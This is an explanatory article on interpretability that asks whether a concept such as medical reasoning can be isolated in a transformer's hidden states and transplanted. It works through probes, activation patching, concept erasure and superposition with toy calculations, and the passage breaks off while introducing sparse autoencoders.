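# Can a concept such as medical reasoning be isolated in a transformer's hidden states and transplanted?

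## What would count as isolating a concept and transplanting it?

Large language models are transformers, neural networks that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, have found that some of these numbers track things a person would recognise, such as the language of a sentence or the continent a city is in. If the numbers behind one concept form a separable piece, an engineer could copy that piece from one computation into another, perhaps in a different model. For example, a developer whose large model handles clinical cases well might hope to move its "medical reasoning" into a smaller one.

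One position holds that nobody can isolate a single concept in a transformer's hidden states, because every informative direction in that space carries every concept. Much of the argument depends on definitions, and the field has more than one for nearly every term in that claim.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer is a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, the hidden state $h \in \mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these vectors develop. The model starts by looking up an initial vector for each token. Each layer then applies a matrix to the hidden state to extract its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

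$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}$$

The hidden state at any layer is the sum of the initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so an early layer's contribution stays available to much later layers unless something in between cancels it. Different layers can also use different parts of the hidden-state space. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers in language models pass information along, found a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's hidden states that works as a channel between layers.

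Researchers look for a concept such as medicine in directions rather than in individual coordinates of $h$, because the coordinates have no special standing. If someone rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. A direction is a unit vector $u$, and its dot product with the hidden state, $u \cdot h$, is a single number. Several directions together span a subspace, which is the set of all their linear combinations.

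### From a concept to a direction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as a factor of variation that can be changed in isolation. Replacing "king" with "queen" changes only the sex, "roi" changes only the language, and "reine" changes both. They call these two concepts causally separable because all four combinations exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable because they cannot vary independently. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use a looser definition, in which a concept is a set of labels that some variable can take, such as 28 professions. Anything an annotator can label is a concept in this sense. It is unclear whether "medical reasoning" meets the stricter definition, since one would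 need pairs of texts that differ only in medical reasoning.

Given labelled texts, the simplest way to get a direction is the difference of means. Take the hidden states of a set $P$ of texts that have the concept and a set $N$ that lack it, average each, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h$$

The alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. The direction is $w$ scaled to unit length. Concepts with many values, such as animals or countries, usually require a subspace.

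Both methods can also capture concepts that merely correlate with the intended one in the data. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe that learns to detect French may also learn to detect men. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about directions derived from a limited set of contrasting examples. A direction that mixes two concepts may therefore reflect the sample rather than the model, so it does not by itself prove that the concepts are entangled in the model.

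The choice of concept can also mislead. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a small transformer that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black stones against white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at one of the middle layers. The model represented the stones linearly by whose they were, a labelling that nobody had tried at first. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation makes sense only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. They also list exceptions to the idea that concepts correspond to directions, such as the circle in which some models arrange the days of the week.

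In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that directions work in a transformer, despite its many nonlinear steps, because the architecture requires them. Some steps, including the last one, are plain matrix multiplications, and whatever such a step extracts must sit in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" would then share a France direction. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vectors for country names with those for indirect mentions of the countries. In 91.5% of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), a name lay closer to mentions of its own country than to mentions of others.

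A linear step computes $w \cdot h$ with the same $w$ in every context, so only movement along $w$ changes its output. Their proof therefore gives a fixed direction for reading France. It doesn't rule out other concepts changing $w \cdot h$ too, so the theorem is consistent with the view that every direction carries every concept.

### Interventions, and what they can move

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the hidden state during a run and watch the output. Steering adds a vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a donor text, saves a hidden state, and copies it over the corresponding state in a recipient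 run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two uses of the method. If patching from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it restores the behaviour, the patched states were sufficient, which is what a transplant requires. Patching the other way shows which states were necessary.

"Transplant" can refer to moving any of four things, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the rest.

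The first is the state of one particular input. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate concepts, uses prompts such as "Paris is in the continent of". Suppose an experimenter overwrites the entire hidden state for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo". If the model now answers "Asia", the experimenter has transplanted Tokyo's continent without isolating it, because Tokyo's language and time zone were transplanted too.

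A concept vector averaged over many inputs loses the details of individual cases and keeps what the inputs have in common, including incidental features. Transplanting it pushes the recipient model towards medical text in general, for example, without giving it information about a particular patient.

One can also move the content of a subspace. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto the subspace, and replace only the part of the recipient's state that lies inside it:

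$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})$$

If the subspace holds only the continent, the model places Paris in Asia but still answers "French" when asked what people there speak. Of the four tests, this one most directly tests the claim that concepts cannot be separated.

The last possibility is a skill, the ability to produce right answers on new inputs. A hidden state holds the results of computation for one token, while the procedure that produces those results depends on the model's weights. Copying a donor's hidden state from a solved case may therefore give the recipient the answer to that case without making it any better at the next one.

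It also matters whether donor and recipient are the same model. A direction at a given layer keeps its meaning from run to run within one model, but it need not mean the same thing in another. Park and colleagues show that transforming the final hidden states by $A^{-\top}$ and the output vectors of the words by $A$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every prediction unchanged. Training therefore need not give two models the same coordinate system, and they may not even have the same number of dimensions. A transplant between them needs an alignment map, a function fitted to convert one model's hidden states into the other's, and a flaw in this map may be the reason a transplant fails.

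### Four tests

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a good representation of a concept. It should be complete, so that one can extract everything relevant to the concept from it, and exclusive, so that one can extract nothing unrelated. These requirements concern information, but a transplant must also change the recipient's behaviour, which adds two more. The transplanted component should be effective, changing the recipient's output as intended, and specific, leaving the rest of the recipient's behaviour unchanged.

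Naowarat and colleagues measure completeness and exclusivity with classifiers. For completeness, they check how well a classifier predicts the concept from inside the subspace (retention) and how well another predicts it from what remains outside (leakage). For exclusivity, they check how poorly a classifier predicts some other concept from inside (purity). When they looked for gender in the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, two standard methods found different subspaces, each with full retention. Gender remained easy to predict from outside the subspace that an ordinary probe found. A model can evidently hold the same information in more than one place, so there may be no single gender component to find. The leftover copy would complicate a transplant, because the recipient would hold the donor's value in one place and its own old value in another.

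For the behavioural pair, Huang and colleagues define two scores. Cause is the share of cases in which swapping the subspace changes the target attribute to the donor's value. Iso is the share in which the other attributes stay as they were. They average the two, but the scores are more informative separately. Doing nothing gives an Iso of 1 and a Cause near 0, while swapping the whole state can give close to the reverse. Both average about one half, although neither isolates anything.

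No experiment can check exclusivity or specificity against every concept, so "nothing else" always means nothing else among the concepts tested. For cities, Huang and colleagues check six attributes, including country, language and latitude.

The informational and behavioural tests can also disagree. A subspace might carry traces of a second concept that a classifier can detect but later layers don't use. It would then fail on exclusivity but pass on specificity. The claim that every direction carries every concept is about exclusivity, so drawing a conclusion from it about how transplants affect behaviour requires a separate argument.

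### Four meanings of "medical reasoning"

Medical reasoning is harder to define than a concept such as "continent". In a case shortened from *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a 45-year-old mechanic has trouble breathing after working on a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweaty and wheezing, and his pupils are narrow. The task is to choose the best treatment. The likely cause is poisoning by an organophosphate, a type of pesticide, and the standard antidote is atropine. Reaching that answer involves at least four things that people call medical reasoning.

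| Sense | In the tractor case | What a successful transplant would do to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The text is about a patient and a treatment | It writes about medicine more often |
| Stored knowledge | Organophosphates narrow the pupils; atropine counteracts them | It gives medical facts it could not give before |
| Clinical procedure | Consider asthma and poisoning, let the pupils decide, treat the cause | It works through unfamiliar cases as a clinician would |
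| General problem solving | Hold several clues together and drop a guess that conflicts with one | It also gets better at finding faults in engines |

Even knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate. Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks by whether they mainly need recall or reasoning, and it classified only 32.8% as reasoning questions. On a balanced test set, the classifier agreed with existing expert labels 81% of the time, while a medical expert who independently relabelled the same questions agreed 79% of the time. A rule based only on the number of words in the question reached 72%. A probe trained on such labels to find "reasoning" in hidden states could therefore be detecting long questions.

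Models perform differently on the two groups. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medical reasoning, scored 56.9% on the knowledge questions and 44.8% on the reasoning questions. This gap doesn't prove that the hidden states represent knowledge and reasoning separately, since the reasoning questions may simply be harder.

The four senses also call for different comparisons. Subtracting the average hidden state of legal texts from that of medical texts gives a vector that mostly represents topic. Getting closer to clinical procedure would require comparing medical questions that need reasoning with ones of equal length that need only recall, then checking that the resulting vector helps more with medical questions than with questions about engines.

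## If every direction mixes concepts, does it follow that none can be isolated?

The claim that every informative direction carries every concept seems to have no standard published statement, and it could mean at least four things. One is that each coordinate of the hidden state responds to many concepts. Another is that the directions researchers get from probes and differences of means do. A stronger version is that almost any direction does. The strongest is that any direction with information about one concept also has information about all the others.

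The version about coordinates is the easiest to settle, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. If a model stored one concept per coordinate, rotating its hidden-state space would mix several concepts into each coordinate, and rotating it back would separate them again. Concepts can therefore be perfectly separable even when every coordinate mixes them. The other three versions are easier to judge with numbers.

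### Two concepts in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states have only two coordinates and that the model stores two values in them: $a$, the amount of medical content in a text, and $b$, the amount of formal reasoning. Raising $a$ by one moves the hidden state by $m = (1, 0)$, and raising $b$ by one moves it by $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. These are the write directions of the two concepts. Their cosine is 0.6, so they are about 53 degrees apart, and the hidden state is

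$$h = a\,m + b\,r$$

The donor text has $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, which gives the state $(3.6, 0.8)$. The recipient has $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, which gives $(3.4, 3.2)$. A successful transplant would raise the recipient's medical value to 3 and leave its reasoning value at 4.

The obvious method, swapping the projection onto $m$ as if it were the medical component, changes very little because the donor's projection is 3.6 and the recipient's is 3.4. The projections are close because $m \cdot h$ equals $a + 0.6b$, so the recipient's high reasoning value makes up for its low medical value. After the swap, the recipient's medical value is still only 1.2. An experimenter who stopped here might well conclude that medicine and reasoning are inseparable in this model.

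The experimenter has used the wrong vector to measure the medical value. A read direction for medicine has to be perpendicular to $r$, so that reasoning doesn't affect it, and $m^* = (1, -0.75)$ is. Its dot product with $m$ is 1 and with $r$ is 0, so $m^* \cdot h$ is exactly $a$. For reasoning, $r^* = (0, 1.25)$ does the same job. (Both vectors have length 1.25 instead of 1, so that the dot product gives the value itself and not a multiple of it.) The transplant now reads with $m^*$ and writes along $m$:

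$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + m\,\big[m^* \cdot (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})\big] = (3.4, 3.2) + 2\,(1, 0) = (5.4, 3.2)$$

Reading the result with $m^*$ and $r^*$ gives 3 and 4, as intended. Using $m^*$ both to read the medical value and to change it causes a different error: it sets the medical value correctly but lowers the reasoning value, because the state does not move along $m^*$ when only the medical content changes.

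| Read with | Write along | New state | Medical value (target 3) | Reasoning value (target 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | $m$ | (3.6, 3.2) | 1.2 | 4 |
| $m^*$ | $m^*$ | (4.68, 2.24) | 3 | 2.8 |
| $m^*$ | $m$ | (5.4, 3.2) | 3 | 4 |

In this example, nearly every direction mixes the two concepts. A direction $u$ gives $u \cdot h = a\,(u \cdot m) + b\,(u \cdot r)$, which depends on both values unless $u$ is perpendicular to $m$ or to $r$. The only exceptions are the directions along two lines, the ones through $m^*$ and $r^*$. The same would be true if $m$ and $r$ were perpendicular, or if each concept had its own coordinate, because a diagonal direction would still depend on both. Almost every direction therefore mixes concepts in any space that holds two of them, even if they are well separated.

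Mixing would be a real obstacle to isolating a concept if it had no exceptions, but then all concepts would have to lie on one line. Suppose $a$ and $b$ vary independently, and every direction with information about reasoning also has information about medicine. Then any direction perpendicular to $m$ must also be perpendicular to $r$, which is possible only if $m$ and $r$ lie on the same line. If this were true of all concepts, a hidden state with thousands of dimensions would hold a single number about all of them, and probes for any two concepts would rank every text in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. The Othello probes described earlier could not work in such a model.

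### The general rule and its price

The construction works for any number of concepts whose write directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Take the write direction $m_i$ of one concept and subtract its projection onto the span of all the other write directions. Something is left over, because $m_i$ doesn't lie in that span. Call the remainder $q$. It is perpendicular to every other write direction, so

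$$m_i^* = \frac{q}{q \cdot m_i}$$

reads concept $i$ and ignores the rest. To get all the read directions at once, put the write directions into the columns of a matrix $M$ and take the rows of $(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top$, which is simply the inverse of $M$ when $M$ is square. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for up to $d$ concepts separated like this. Write directions in a real model can meet this condition while being far from perpendicular.

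Reading a concept gets noisier as the angle between its write direction and the others shrinks. Real hidden states vary for reasons unrelated to the concepts of interest, and a longer read vector amplifies that variation. If $\theta$ is the angle between a concept's unit write direction and the span of the others, the read vector has length $1/\sin\theta$ and multiplies the noise by the same factor. In the example this factor is 1.25. At a cosine of 0.99, the two write directions are 8 degrees apart and the factor is about 7, which multiplies the noise variance by about fifty.

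A small angle between $m$ and $r$ also magnifies errors in the estimated directions. If the estimate of $r$ is one degree too far from $m$, the medical reading will include about 2% of the reasoning value at the angle used in the example, but 11% when the cosine is 0.99. As the angle shrinks, such errors can make the separation useless in practice even though it remains possible in principle.

Read and write directions also differ in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them in 150 linear probes, each trained to distinguish two classes of hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the hidden states gives its activation pattern, the direction along which the states move as the probe's output changes. This pattern was nearly parallel to the difference between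 the two class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The probe's weights were far from both directions, with a median cosine to the pattern of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

The reason is that a probe can put weight on some dimensions only to cancel noise they share with informative ones, as the $-0.75$ in $m^*$ does. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to a read vector 3.3 times as long as it would be with nothing to cancel. Some of the gap may be sampling error, though, because the weights changed with the training questions while the patterns hardly did.

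The same mistake is easy to make when decoding brain recordings. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* explains that, in brain-computer interfaces, a large weight on an electrode does not show that the electrode's signal resembles the decoded component. Inverting the matrix of weights gives the component's pattern, just as inverting the matrix of $m^*$ and $r^*$ returns $m$ and $r$.

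The directions that standard methods find often mix concepts because writing a concept into a hidden state and reading it out require different vectors. Even a perfect difference of means returns only the writing vector, $m$, and even a perfect probe returns only the reading vector, $m^*$. An experiment that uses either vector for both purposes will show entanglement even if the concepts are separable.

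### When the concepts themselves go together

So far $a$ and $b$ have varied independently, but in real text they may not. If medical texts in some collection contain more formal reasoning than the other texts, the difference of means becomes

$$v = \Delta a\; m + \Delta b\; r$$

where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ are the average differences in medical content and in reasoning. With $\Delta a = 2$ and $\Delta b = 1$, the supposed medical direction is $(2.6, 0.8)$, and steering along it adds one unit of reasoning for every two of medicine. Balancing the collection so that $\Delta b = 0$ removes this contamination.

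Balancing one collection of texts doesn't change how often the concepts occur together elsewhere. Suppose the medical and reasoning values each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 across texts. The vector $m^*$ still gives only the medical value, but that value now predicts 25% of the variance in reasoning. A direction that carries medical information but no linear information about reasoning gives $a - 0.5b$, which is only the part of the medical value $a$ that the reasoning value $b$ does not linearly predict. No direction can give the whole medical value and be uninformative about reasoning, so a representation of medicine cannot be both complete and exclusive here, in the terms used earlier. If the correlation rises to 1, the strongest version of the claim holds without exception, because any direction that carries information about one value also carries information about the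 other.

This is a fact about the texts, and it would hold equally for a model that kept each concept in its own coordinate, or for two columns of scores from human annotators. Naowarat and colleagues therefore warn that good disentanglement cannot be achieved when the concepts themselves are entangled. This does not affect the transplant in the example, because the transplant changes one hidden state, and neither $m$ nor $m^*$ depends on how often the two values occur together.

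*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how correlation between concepts can make a test of separation misleading. Its toy language uses only two verb forms, "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%), so "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. The hidden state stores the verb on one axis and its grammatical number on the other. Erasing the number axis is the right way to remove grammatical number, but all 0.88 bits of information about number remain because number can still be inferred from the verb. Removing all of that information would require erasing the entire hidden state.

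Their remedy is to measure the information under an artificial distribution that pairs every number component with every verb component independently. By that measure, erasing the number axis succeeds completely. However, the measurement involves hidden states that no text produces, such as a plural "go". Transplants run the same risk, since a recipient state with a rare combination of values may be unlike anything the later layers processed in training.

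### What it costs to erase a concept

Concept erasure has a stricter goal than setting one value and leaving the others alone. After the edit, no linear probe should predict the concept better than a constant guess, whichever convex loss function is used to score it. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that this holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. Equivalently, every coordinate must have zero covariance with the concept's labels.

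Many edits meet the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the hidden states least on average:

$$h' = h - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}\,W\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean hidden state, $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between hidden states and labels, and $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the space so that the hidden states vary equally in all directions. The matrix $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ projects onto the part of the whitened space that covaries with the labels, and $W^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $W$, undoes the whitening. The formula isolates the part of the hidden state responsible for the correlation with the labels and subtracts it.

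For a concept with a single numerical value, and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the hidden states, the formula simplifies to

$$h' = h - c\;\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}, \qquad c = \Sigma_{hz}$$

The fraction measures the concept using one vector, $\Sigma^{-1}c$, and the edit changes the hidden state along another, $c$. Earlier erasure methods used a single direction for both, on the assumption that the projection should be orthogonal.

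Now erase medical content from the two-dimensional example, with variances of 1, a correlation of 0.5 and means of zero. The covariance vector is $c = m + 0.5r$, and the read direction is $m^*$, so

$$h' = a\,m + b\,r - a\,(m + 0.5\,r) = (b - 0.5a)\,r$$

The variance of $b - 0.5a$ is $1 + 0.25 - 0.5 = 0.75$. Reasoning keeps 75% of its variance and loses the 25% that medical content could predict. In general, a correlation of $\rho$ leaves a share of $1 - \rho^2$, which is 19% at $\rho = 0.9$ and zero at $\rho = 1$.

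Setting the medical value to zero gives $h - a\,m = b\,r$. This leaves reasoning intact, but a probe can still predict the medical value from what remains, with a correlation of 0.5. LEACE is therefore better for hiding medical content, while plain subtraction is better for removing the medical component and keeping the rest.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an edit can't meet both requirements and still let a linear probe read the diagnosis. In its example, hospitals share numerical summaries of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung and want to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which is much more common in patients with that diagnosis. If an edit makes the average vector the same with and without a tube among patients who share a diagnosis, the overall averages for patients with and without a tube differ by $\beta(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. Here $\beta$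 is the difference in the rate of the diagnosis between patients with and without a tube, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average vectors with and without the diagnosis. LEACE requires the overall difference to be zero. Since $\beta$ isn't zero, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ would have to be equal, and a linear probe could no longer detect a collapsed lung.

The example has the same problem because LEACE leaves $b - 0.5a$, from which anyone who knows the reasoning value can work out the medical value exactly. In their X-ray data, He and colleagues found such a leak, with chest-tube status still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. Their experiments use image models, but the proof applies to any set of vectors.

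EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* derives an even smaller edit for when the true label of every text is available. It warns that this edit can increase the information available to nonlinear methods, because the edit depends on the label.

Erasing a concept can do little damage even to concepts correlated with it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The damage also depends heavily on the erasure method. When they removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between features. Removing random subspaces had no effect. An experimenter with only the older method would have attributed about two and a half times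 as much damage to the loss of part-of-speech information, and could have mistaken the excess for entanglement between concepts.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes and the data used to fit the eraser. Naowarat and colleagues used three separate data sets, one to fit the eraser, one to train the probes and one to test them, and found that the probes could still recover some of the erased information from unseen speech data.

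### Unmixing concepts without labels

The calculations above took $m$ and $r$ as known. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to recover such directions without labels. They treat concepts as hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_\ell$, such as topic or tense, that jointly generate a text, and they allow these variables to depend on each other. A model trained to predict the next token will then, under certain assumptions, have final hidden states of the form

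$$h(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + k$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $k$ is a constant vector. Each column of $A$ is a write direction, and what the model writes along it is the logarithm of the probability that a concept has a given value. The theorem says that hidden states are mixtures, as the sceptic of isolation holds, but linear mixtures, which is the kind that linear algebra can sometimes undo.

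It needs three assumptions. The tokens' output vectors must vary enough to span the space, which is a mild assumption. The text so far must leave almost no doubt about the concepts behind it. Switching from one next token to another must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. The second assumption fits medical reasoning poorly. In the tractor case, a reader cannot tell asthma from poisoning before reaching the mention of narrow pupils, and such doubts matter for a hidden state in the middle of a diagnosis.

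Even if the theorem holds, the mixture can be split into concepts in more than one way. The state $a\,m + b\,r$ also equals $(a + 0.6b)\,(1,0) + 0.8b\,(0,1)$, which describes the same data using two different "concepts". To choose among the solutions, Liu and colleagues assume that only a few concepts are active in any one text. They apply this preference to the probabilities rather than their logarithms, because a logarithm of zero means a probability of one, which would make the concept fully active.

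They compared the method with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to reconstruct a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The test used 27 concepts for which there were existing pairs of texts differing in only that concept. Components from the best variant correlated at roughly 0.70 to 0.80 with estimates from supervised probes, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs. At 0.70 to 0.80, a component shares about half to two thirds of its variance with the probe's estimate, so the unmixing is partial. The method's advantage over SAEs in classifying texts from few examples, tested across 113 datasets, was not statistically significant.

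### When mixing does make isolation impossible

A linear method cannot isolate a concept whose write direction is a linear combination of the other concepts' write directions. If legal content is added to the example with write direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, its read direction would have to be perpendicular to both $m$ and $r$, and the only such vector in the plane is the zero vector. A model with more concepts than dimensions must have this problem for some of them, unless something limits how many are active at once.

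Isolation also fails in practice when the angle between the two concepts' directions is too small relative to the noise. If the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of the medical value in the example has an error of about 0.6. If the cosine between the directions were 0.99, the error would be 3.5, which is larger than the difference of 2 between donor and recipient.

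A third obstacle is that the hidden state may not be a sum of separate contributions. If the medical write direction changed as the reasoning value rose, no fixed $m$ and $m^*$ would work for all texts. A nonlinear method might still distinguish the concepts, but there would be no single vector to transplant.

Finally, two concepts cannot be separated if they always occur together. If $a$ always equals $b$, every hidden state lies on the line through $(1.6, 0.8)$, and no method can recover $m$ and $r$ from those states. Medical topic and clinical procedure come close to this. Texts can have both, neither, or the topic alone, but almost none describe a clinical procedure without medical content. The three available combinations are enough to estimate both write directions if the contributions add up, but checking that they do would require texts with the fourth.

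## What happens when a model holds more concepts than dimensions?

A model that holds more concepts than dimensions can't have an exact read direction for every concept, and language models probably hold far more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that these models store information about people who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, and a model with a few thousand dimensions doesn't have enough to give each person a separate one. They explain this by superposition, in which the model gives each feature (the usual word for a small concept that a network represents) its own direction, but the directions can't all be perpendicular because there are more of them than dimensions. The idea was older, but as far as they knew, nobody had clearly demonstrated it in a neural network.

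Their demonstration used a tiny network that compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter hidden vector and then tries to restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

A network with two hidden dimensions and a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, was given five features to store. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When all five mattered equally and each was active only 5% of the time, it stored them all as the corners of a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never helps.

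### Three concepts in a plane

For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with write directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are medicine, law and sport:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

None of the three concepts has an exact read direction, for the same reason as in the earlier example with legal content. The toy network reads medicine approximately, by taking the dot product with $v_1$ itself. The cosine between any two of the directions is $-0.5$, so each active concept lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength.

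| Active at strength 1 | Hidden state | Readings (medicine, law, sport) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Medicine and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If each of the three concepts is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 95% of the states with any active concept have exactly one, and the ReLU makes those readings exact. When two concepts are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out.

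A transplant would suffer from the same interference. Adding medicine at strength 1 to a recipient state about law cuts the law reading from 1 to 0.5. Deleting everything along $v_1$ also removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the law and sport directions. Elhage and colleagues warn that under superposition one cannot simply remove a direction, even if one knows that it belongs to a feature.

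The state containing both medicine and law has not lost any information, though. If strengths can't be negative and at most two concepts are active, $(0.5, 0.87)$ can only come from medicine and law at strength 1 each. To recover those strengths, a decoder must first determine that sport is inactive and then solve for the other two, which no fixed dot product can do.

### The same arithmetic in 4,096 dimensions

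In general, taking the dot product of the hidden state with concept $i$'s own direction gives the concept's strength $z_i$ plus interference from everything else:

$$v_i \cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Interference is much weaker in a large model because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Their typical cosine in $d$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Llama 3 8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves noise of about $\sqrt{100}/64 \approx 0.16$, well below the signal from a feature of strength 1.

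Reading one known concept is easier than finding which of a million concepts are active. Suppose an experimenter treats any reading above 0.5 as active. Noise alone will push an inactive concept over this threshold about 0.07% of the time, which hardly matters for a single concept. Across a million concepts, it produces nearly 700 false alarms per token, compared with 100 concepts that really are active. Raising the threshold to 0.74 leaves about one false alarm per token but misses about five of the 100 active concepts.

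The directions in a trained model need not be random. In the toy networks, features that occurred together were often at right angles to each other, which reduces interference where it would do the most damage.

### What a model can store and what it can read out

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two properties that the literature has often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means the hidden state is a sum of write directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means every feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the hidden state gives the feature's value to within an error $\epsilon$. The triangle has linear representation but not linear accessibility, at least when two concepts are active.

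They then ask how many dimensions $d$ a model needs to store $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at once. If a nonlinear decoder may do the reading, older results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that a number of dimensions on the order of

$$d \sim k \log\frac{m}{k}$$

is enough. For linear reading, Garg and colleagues prove that $d$ must be at least on the order of the left-hand side below, and that the right-hand side is enough:

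$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k} \;\lesssim\; d \;\lesssim\; k^2 \log m$$

The number of dimensions a model needs grows only logarithmically with its total number of features, so it can store exponentially many features relative to its dimensions and still read them linearly. The number of features active at once has a much larger effect. Ten times as many active features need roughly ten times as many dimensions with nonlinear decoding, but closer to a hundred times as many with linear decoding.

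The square comes from the worst case, where the interference from $k$ active features all has the same sign. Their cosines with the feature of interest must then each be below $\epsilon/k$ to keep the total error below $\epsilon$. Cosines between random directions shrink only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow with the square of $k/\epsilon$. Neither choosing probe vectors that differ from the write directions nor adding a ReLU helps much.

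For a model of ordinary size, with a million features and 4,096 dimensions, the formula in their proof guarantees an error within 0.5 only when at most four features are active. The earlier calculation found that a reading was usually good even with 100 active features. The results are compatible because the guarantee must hold for every possible combination of features, including ones that may never occur in text.

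A failed linear probe does not show that a concept is absent, because the hidden state may store it in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read. A linear transplant would then fail too. However, the model's next layer also begins with dot products, so it could not use such a concept in a single step either. The concepts a model uses immediately are therefore likely to be linearly accessible.

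Garg and colleagues also show that the angle between two write directions is a poor guide to whether the concepts are separable. They construct a set of features that all remain readable even though their write directions point in nearly the same direction, as do their probe vectors. As in the earlier example with two concepts, this requires longer vectors. If all the vectors have a length close to 1, each feature's write direction must nearly coincide with its probe vector.

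### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

These calculations take the write directions as known. To find them in a real model, researchers often train an SAE. It starts by turning the hidden state into a long list of numbers $f$, one for each entry in a dictionary of perhaps tens of thousands of directions. From that list it then rebuilds the hidden state:

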